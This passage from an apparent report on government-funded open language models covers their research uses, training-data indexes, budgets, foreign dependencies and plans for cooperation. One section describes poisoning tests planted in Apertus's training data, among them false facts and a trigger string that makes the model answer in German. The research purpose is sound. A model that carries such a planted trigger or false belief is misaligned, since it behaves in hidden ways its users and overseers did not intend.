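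At the earliest checkpoints, most features responded to random fragments in both languages. Later, more of them responded to only one language. Towards the end, the share that responded to both rose again, and these features now responded to the same meaning in English and Japanese. The model seems to have learned each language separately before connecting them. This would partly explain why a model can use knowledge from English text when answering in another language. That ability is one argument for the mostly English training mixes of LLM-jp-4 and Prelude. But the study covers one small model, and Japanese made up about a third of its training corpus, so it doesn't show how well these connections form for a language with a tiny share of the text.

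In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3 and Apertus because both come with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. They gave the models prompts in which a superficial pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one test, the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3, but the next sum equals 8, so a model that copies the pattern answers 4.

The team found that models' ability to resist such patterns swings suddenly during training, rather than improving steadily as people usually assume. Olmo 3 32B got 81 per cent right after 2.17 trillion tokens, nothing right after 2.19 trillion and 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The choice of checkpoint also affected the results of later training. After the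 same mathematics training, a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3 per cent on the science benchmark GPQA, while one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8.

Developers usually build on the last checkpoint, which may not be the best one, and outsiders who have only the final weights cannot check whether it is. The main results are for Olmo 3, and the Apertus results are in an appendix. Prelude's checkpoints are also about 20 billion tokens apart, so researchers could repeat the test on a European model.

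Apertus has a similar supporting role in *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), which examines how a model's internal activity on different kinds of questions changes during training. The study tracks these changes across seven Olmo checkpoints and uses 11 Apertus 8B checkpoints to check whether they also occur in a separately trained model. Few other models of this size come with enough checkpoints for such a comparison.

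### Searching the training text

Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues built a search index for the Apertus training data, described in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025). The index records which documents contain each word, so a search does not have to read the whole corpus. It covers 8.6 trillion of the data's 15.2 trillion tokens, about twice as many as the largest earlier index of this kind. Unlike that index, it can easily find misspelt words and combinations of terms.

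The team used the index to search for slurs and obscenities in several languages, and for 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical warfare agents. It argues that anyone can remove an open model's refusals, so safety depends on what the model learned in the first place. A word search can find pages that mention a chemical, but someone still has to judge whether they contain usable instructions. The index also leaves out more than 40 per cent of the training text.

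The planted test passages in Apertus's training data have produced less so far. The Apertus team planted them partly to find out whether a small amount of malicious text can change a model's behaviour permanently. The first technical report, *Apertus*, gives the amounts:

- For each false claim about a Pokémon character, the team added 50 documents in three styles, to compete with correct information elsewhere in the corpus.
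- It included 50 conversations twice each to teach the model to answer in German after a certain string.
- It adapted an existing dataset, with 15 documents about each of 100 invented events, and repeated some of them 10, 100 or 1,000 times, to test whether the model remembers facts as well as exact wording.
- It gave some random strings different openings so that the Goldfish method would drop different tokens from each copy.

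Nobody appears to have published results on whether the false facts or the German replies survived post-training. Version 1.5 continues from the first version's weights, so researchers could also test whether they survived another two to four trillion tokens of training.

Many of these researchers are close to the projects. Inaba and several co-authors work at NII or at universities that take part in LLM-jp. Two of the four people who wrote the search index study also worked on Apertus 1.5. The study by Wen and colleagues, who work at Berkeley, Stanford and Google DeepMind, is better evidence that outsiders find the published checkpoints useful.

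### Reuse by other projects and companies

The public projects have shared training text more than models:

| Published material | Made by | Reused in |
|---|---|---|
| HPLT web text | A multilingual web-text project | OpenEuroLLM's 38 single-language models, Prelude, Soofi S |
| MultiSynt/MT translations | Prompsit with members of OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM | Prelude, Soofi S |
| Romansh translation material | University of Zurich, for Lia Rumantscha | Apertus 1.5 |
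| Apertus weights | Swiss AI Initiative | SEA-LION, MeditronFO, Ticino's translator |

HPLT has had the widest effect of these projects. None of the five main projects has started from another's weights, although the licences of Apertus and EuroLLM would have allowed it, because each team wanted to choose its own languages and data. As a result, several European models of similar size have been trained separately at public expense.

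The companies known to use this work are mostly firms that build products on other people's models, such as Artificialy and Proton. It is much harder to tell whether the developers of the strongest models train on public corpora such as HPLT, because they keep most of their training text secret. The training data summaries required by the EU's AI Act may reveal some of it.

The projects also train people who can work elsewhere. Soofi's three technical leads worked on the earlier German model Teuken, and LLM-jp employs about 50 graduate students as research assistants. The technical report on *Apertus 1.5* lists about 130 people from eight Swiss institutions. For people outside the Apertus project, the Hack Apertus page on Hugging Face advertises two-day events in six Swiss cities, where teams build prototypes with the model. The series began in October 2026 and ends with a final in St. Gallen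 in May 2027.

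## Why governments paid, and which dependencies remain

Governments funded these models for reasons other than winning users, and each put a different reason first. Apertus has seventy known deployments, which would be a poor return if Switzerland had paid mainly for users.

### The reasons governments gave

Germany funded Soofi mainly to help its industry. The money came from the economy ministry, and heise online explained at the launch that Europe had no language model large enough for companies to adapt to their own fields. It compared this with cloud computing, where many European firms merely use technology that foreign companies control.

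Jörg Bienert, a co-founder of the German AI Association, which coordinates Soofi, adds the fear of losing access. He told Ermisch that the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a wake-up call. Companies that use American services also have to store sensitive data in outside computing centres and accept the provider's prices. Soofi was nine months old by the time of the suspension and had finished pretraining in May, so the suspension cannot have been a reason to start it. But it gave a concrete example to people who had warned in general terms. In December 2025, for instance, the University of Edinburgh had listed "uncertain availability" among the risks of relying on OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta.

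Suppliers cannot take back downloaded weights, so the fear of losing access is a reason to keep a copy of some downloadable model, even a Chinese one. Ermisch responds that users of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, cannot tell what its developers may have censored.

The European Commission gives more weight to languages. It describes OpenEuroLLM first as a family of models for all official EU languages, then mentions transparency, compliance with the AI Act and use by European businesses. EuroLLM also grew out of gaps in language access, according to the University of Edinburgh. The Commission has industrial aims for OpenEuroLLM too. It presents the project on a platform for investment in critical technologies and expects it to help small firms adopt AI cheaply.

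The language argument for public funding is strongest for small languages. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) cites estimates that only about 10 per cent of current models' training data is in languages other than English. Companies' models still do well in the larger languages, and the public models are ahead only in a few languages, such as Romansh and Estonian.

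In Switzerland, open science and public accountability come first. In slides from April, Schlag (2026), one of the leaders of Apertus, argued that power over commercial AI lies with a few private companies, mainly in China and the United States, whose data practices are opaque and include the use of illegal data. Schlag added that many languages and cultures are missing, especially from open-weight models, and that current models cannot provide the transparency that the EU's AI Act requires. The Swiss AI Initiative also wants small firms and start-ups to use its work, but it describes itself first of all as an open-science effort.

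Two Japanese ministries have supported LLM-jp, probably for different reasons. The education and science ministry funds the research centre at NII, and this fits the community's original concern about secretive companies. The economy ministry's GENIAC programme also supports companies, so it is closer to industrial policy, though research matters most for LLM-jp.

The Dutch economy ministry pays for GPT-NL, whose developers care most about lawful data. One of its three partners is the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which works with criminal evidence, so keeping sensitive material in the country is probably also important. Singapore mainly wants models that work in the languages of its region.

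Training specialists is a secondary aim of nearly all these projects. Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS told heise online that Soofi would help keep talented researchers in Germany. Bienert says the country has plenty of talent and theoretical knowledge but needs such projects to put them into practice. OpenEuroLLM held its first winter school in February 2026, according to the project's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*.

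A country that has built a model keeps the weights, but it may lose the people who could build the next one. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) reports that American technology firms hire away many of the AI specialists whom ETH Zurich and EPFL educate. Some model builders do stay, such as Soofi's technical leads, who came from the Teuken project.

### Money and computing time

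| Project | Budget | GPU hours | Partners | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus and other research) | 20 million francs from the ETH Domain | Over 10 million to start with | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, with researchers from over 10 institutions | Since December 2023 |
| LLM-jp | Several ministry grants | Separate grants on successive machines | NII, with a community of 2,600 members | Since May 2023 |
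| EuroLLM | Horizon Europe funding | 2 million for its next models, besides earlier grants | At least six | Models since 2024 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 37.4 million euros, of which 20.65 million from the EU | Over 10 million | 20 | February 2025 to January 2028 |
| Soofi | About 20 million euros | About 253,000 for the main run | Nine, and a trade association | September 2025 to July 2026 |
| GPT-NL | 13.5 million euros | About 290,000 | Three | Since November 2023 |

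The hours are not fully comparable, because one of Soofi's new chips does several times as much work in an hour as an older chip. The Swiss figures also cover more than Apertus. The initiative opened its third call for large research projects in early 2026, and it says it can draw on the expertise of more than 800 researchers in Switzerland.

Small countries pay more per person. The Swiss grant comes to about two francs per resident, while the EU's share of OpenEuroLLM comes to less than five cents per EU resident.

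The four budgets stated in the table add up to roughly 90 million euros, spread over several years. Meta, the company behind Llama, reported about 72 billion dollars of capital spending for 2025, or almost 200 million dollars a day. Even with the Swiss and OpenEuroLLM computing hours added at two dollars each, the total is less than Meta spent in one day. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of Meta's data centres serve its social networks and advertising as well as AI research. But the EU had only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, compared with about 72 per cent for the United States, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026).

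The same sums can look large to other scientists in the same country. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, according to Swissinfo, and Oleg Lavrovsky of the Apertus team acknowledges that people disagree about how to divide those resources.

### What still comes from abroad

All five main projects trained their current models on NVIDIA chips. OpenEuroLLM ran its earlier experiments on AMD chips, which are also American. The other layers vary more:

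| Model | Operator of the training computer | Design | Who selected most of the English web text | Foreign models that wrote or judged training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | CSCS, Switzerland | Meta's Llama, with changes | Mostly Hugging Face | Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama |
| LLM-jp-4 | AIST, Japan | OpenAI's GPT-2 for the first LLM-jp model, newer ones since | LLM-jp, with Qwen's help | OpenAI's gpt-oss, Qwen |
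| EuroLLM | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain | Close to Llama | Hugging Face | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek |
| Prelude 9B | CINECA, Italy | Close to Qwen 3 | The American-led DCLM project, NVIDIA | No post-trained version yet |
| Soofi S | T-Systems, Germany | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, unchanged | NVIDIA | The models behind NVIDIA's synthetic text |

What matters about each layer is how quickly a foreign supplier could do harm and how hard it would be to replace.

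Suppliers can act fastest at the hosting layer, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, but hosting is also the easiest layer to replace if the weights are open. Public AI, a non-profit service that offers Apertus and other public models online, lists Amazon Web Services and Intel among its partners. Staff there helped build the software layer that also helps host EuroLLM and the Spanish model ALIA. If Amazon withdrew, Public AI could move the models to another company. CSCS now also runs Apertus 1.5 on its own machines for Swiss researchers, according to EPFL's article on *Apertus 1.5*.

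The public projects are strongest in the computers they use for training. Four of the five main models were trained on machines operated by public bodies, and the fifth was trained in Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich. However, LLM-jp ran the first part of its 172B training on Google Cloud.

Chips are the hardest dependence to remove. Export restrictions would not stop installed chips from working, but they could prevent a project from buying its next machine. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. Japan and Germany were exempt, but Switzerland was not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. No project has an alternative of comparable speed from its own country, and switching from NVIDIA to AMD would still leave it dependent on an American supplier.

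Software makes NVIDIA's chips harder to replace. Apertus, EuroLLM and LLM-jp's 172B model were trained with versions of NVIDIA's Megatron program, and Soofi used a newer relative of it. Anyone can copy and change the code, so NVIDIA cannot withdraw it, but it runs fastest on NVIDIA's chips. EPFL AI Center's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit*, an account of a February 2026 meeting of open-model developers, says such programs are hard to avoid without losing performance, and warns that relying on them could become a problem when other kinds of chip appear. OpenEuroLLM is best prepared for this because its software already runs on both AMD and NVIDIA clusters.

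Model designs are the least important dependency, because any team can use a design indefinitely once a company has published it. The Apertus team's changes to Llama's design show that a public project can also improve on a company's design.

Dependence on web text is harder to judge. The teams have their own copies of the data, so a withdrawal would mainly hurt outsiders and future models. But American developers have already influenced the existing models by deciding which English pages counted as good. Most projects accepted that selection. LLM-jp graded the pages again, but with a Chinese model. For other languages, European and Japanese groups did more of the selection themselves, though most of the pages still came from Common Crawl, the American archive.

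Of the remaining dependencies, the use of foreign models to write and judge training text is probably the least obvious when a model is called "sovereign". These foreign models influence how a public model reasons, which answers it prefers and possibly which political assumptions it makes. For example, Qwen judged whether answers followed Apertus's Swiss charter. The teams can choose among several foreign models, and suppliers can't withdraw the current ones because the weights are open. But the teams can't easily use a public model instead, because none is as good a judge.

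In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), CSCS director Thomas Schulthess says a country can be digitally sovereign but cannot be autonomous. Hoeijmakers, the Dutch consultant, points out that Switzerland still relies on NVIDIA and a much wider international supply chain. He suggests judging a dependence by whether a country can replace it. By that test, the projects do well on hosting, reasonably well on data and badly on chips.

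### Is sovereignty worth paying for?

Supporters' best argument for these projects is that a country needs a fallback and people who understand it, even if it buys most of its AI elsewhere. They don't claim that the projects remove foreign dependence. A ministry that can translate confidential documents with its own model can refuse a price rise for that task. It also has specialists who can tell when a supplier exaggerates. Bienert makes the argument about prices and access. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at the Swiss company Artificialy, makes the argument about quality. He told Swissinfo that his company uses Apertus because "it's a good model," not out of charity.

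Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, emphasises ownership in his introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). He groups the Swiss model with Māori speech recognition and an East African tool for diagnosing diseased cassava plants, and argues that their makers could not have rented any of these and now own them. This argument is strongest where no company offers the product, as with Romansh, and weaker for general reasoning or code, which companies sell.

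A fallback's value also depends on how far it lags behind the leading models. Federico Magnolfi, who leads language processing at Artificialy, estimates that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at release. He told Swissinfo that this gap was enormous in a field that advances every three months. It may not matter much for translating forms, but it could matter a great deal for finding security holes before attackers do.

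One group of critics thinks the sums are too small. In late November 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists published an open letter to the EU's heads of state and government and the presidents of the Council and the Commission. The signatories, who call themselves The54, include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion and the heads of the translation company DeepL and the voice company ElevenLabs. Kostanic reports that Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist in Warsaw who helped start the initiative, blames separate national projects and duplicated research networks for holding Europe back. With 35 national models, many teams pay for the same steps, including collecting web text, building a tokenizer and learning to keep a large training run stable.

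This is a serious objection to how governments spend, not to whether they should. The54 wants dedicated AI funding in the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, flagship research institutions, simpler rules and stronger capital markets. Supporters of national projects can reply that the duplication is partly intentional, since people learn to train models by training them. That reply justifies several teams better than 35. It is also unclear whether a pooled budget would change much. If all 35 countries or projects had spent as much as OpenEuroLLM, the total would be about 1.3 billion euros, which Meta spent in about a week.

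Other critics would rather governments bought or adapted an existing model. Mozilla's figures support their case. In September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed one on a capability index and cost 60 per cent as much. A government can download such a model and spend its money on adapting it, as Japan's Swallow team does.

But Mozilla also found that none of the 16 notable open-weight releases it examined came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The supply of open-weight models can change quickly, too. Krikorian writes that within six weeks a major American laboratory had returned to publishing weights, and Washington had debated and rejected a ban, apparently on some open models. A country that only adapts foreign models depends on decisions like these for every new version.

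The third criticism is that "sovereign" is a grand name for an ordinary subsidy. People who mocked the Groningen project for fine-tuning Qwen were making a version of this criticism. The strongest evidence for it is where the money goes. Soofi's computing contract went to Deutsche Telekom, which had bought its chips from NVIDIA. AMD owns the Finnish laboratory that co-leads OpenEuroLLM and appears among the beneficiaries on the Commission's page. The Commission also describes OpenEuroLLM's benefits much as it would describe those of any support for small businesses.

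Subsidies are not necessarily wasteful. Governments routinely subsidise research and young industries, and expect papers, trained people or sales in return. A project described as "sovereign" can avoid this accounting, because a fallback is valuable even if nobody uses it. A funder could prevent this by naming the situation the fallback is for, which would replace "digital sovereignty" with a goal that auditors can test, such as "The migration office must be able to translate files if every foreign service stops."

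### Why pay for a model that everyone can use?

Some of these aims conflict with publishing the model. A country that pays for an open model also helps its neighbours, competitors and the foreign companies it wants to depend on less. Singapore used Apertus without paying for its pretraining, and the licence allows an American company to do the same.

The Swiss welcome this. Lavrovsky told Swissinfo that the team wanted to create a foundation for others, and that adaptations such as Singapore's are "exactly what's happening". The Swiss AI Initiative now advertises Apertus as a global foundation. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* reports that a speaker at an international discussion presented Switzerland as proof that smaller nations can lead through quality and diplomacy, not only through size.

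A country that funds an open model loses little by sharing it. Ticino's translator works just as well when Singapore has a copy of the model. The funding country also keeps what others can't download, including the experienced team, the supercomputer and the power to decide what goes into the next version. Openness also gives others a reason to trust the model. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his organisation chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model and how it was trained. If the Swiss model had been closed, Singapore would have depended on it in the same way that it depends on American models.

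Fully open models have two drawbacks. The first, according to Teo, is that developers have to do without some data, which lowers performance. Binaghi agrees that quality may be slightly lower but thinks the gain in sovereignty is worth it. The second is that every government has a reason to wait for another to pay. If Singapore can get a documented model for the price of fine-tuning it, so can Austria or Portugal, and a country that reasons this way contributes nothing to the next version.

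GPT-NL's developers took a different approach and chose a controlled licence, which prevents other countries from building on the model freely. So far, projects that wanted more control over who uses their models have contributed less to the other projects.

### Plans for working together

If everyone can use the results, it makes sense to share the cost. The Swiss AI Initiative has organised a series of meetings on this. The second, at EPFL on 9 February 2026, brought together developers, computing centres and policymakers. The Swiss AI Initiative's *International Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* lists shared access to computers for large training runs among the meeting's aims.

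Participants there suggested that sovereign AI need not mean one model per country. Some spoke informally of a "NATO of AI", a coalition whose members would still develop their own models but would pool computing time where that made sense, agree on technical standards and share evaluation methods. No central authority would run the work. The EPFL AI Center describes the idea as exploratory.

Public AI has proposed going further, with an "Airbus for AI" that would combine existing national laboratories and companies in a new laboratory able to compete with the leaders. The Airbus and NATO comparisons suggest different answers to The54's complaint. Airbus makes one range of aircraft, so an Airbus for AI would end most of the duplication but leave fewer countries with a complete team. NATO's members keep their own armies, so following that example would preserve the national teams and much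 of the duplication. The February participants also disagreed about how to organise the work. Some wanted a small core team that can decide quickly, and others wanted a wide network that can try many things at once. The debate about OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners involved a similar disagreement.

One of the more immediate proposals was to share training settings, data mixtures and failed experiments more widely. Developers of open models publish papers but tend to exchange these details privately, so other teams repeat the same mistakes. Sharing findings such as LLM-jp's discovery about the optimiser setting ε could help other teams avoid this. Participants also wanted better ways to collect feedback from users, and joint representation to regulators, because a model that is legal to train in one country may be illegal to train in another. They also wanted engineers to get academic credit for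 maintaining software, since universities mostly reward publications.

The EPFL AI Center said participants at the next meeting would turn these themes into recommendations for policymakers and funders, and start to agree on common channels and formats for sharing knowledge. The Swiss AI Initiative held that meeting on 30 September 2026 under the title "Blueprints for Global Collaboration". The February plans were for coordination and did not include a joint model or budget.

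Companies have started their own effort. By the end of September the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, had launched an industry group, described in its *Sovereign AI Foundation*. Members will compare their dependence on AI suppliers, evaluate open-source alternatives and write guidance on keeping a choice of suppliers.

The projects still depend on national and EU budgets. Soofi's partners have not announced funding for a second phase, and OpenEuroLLM's funding runs until January 2028, when the EU's next long-term budget begins. The Apertus team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027, the year Switzerland intends to host an international AI summit in Geneva.
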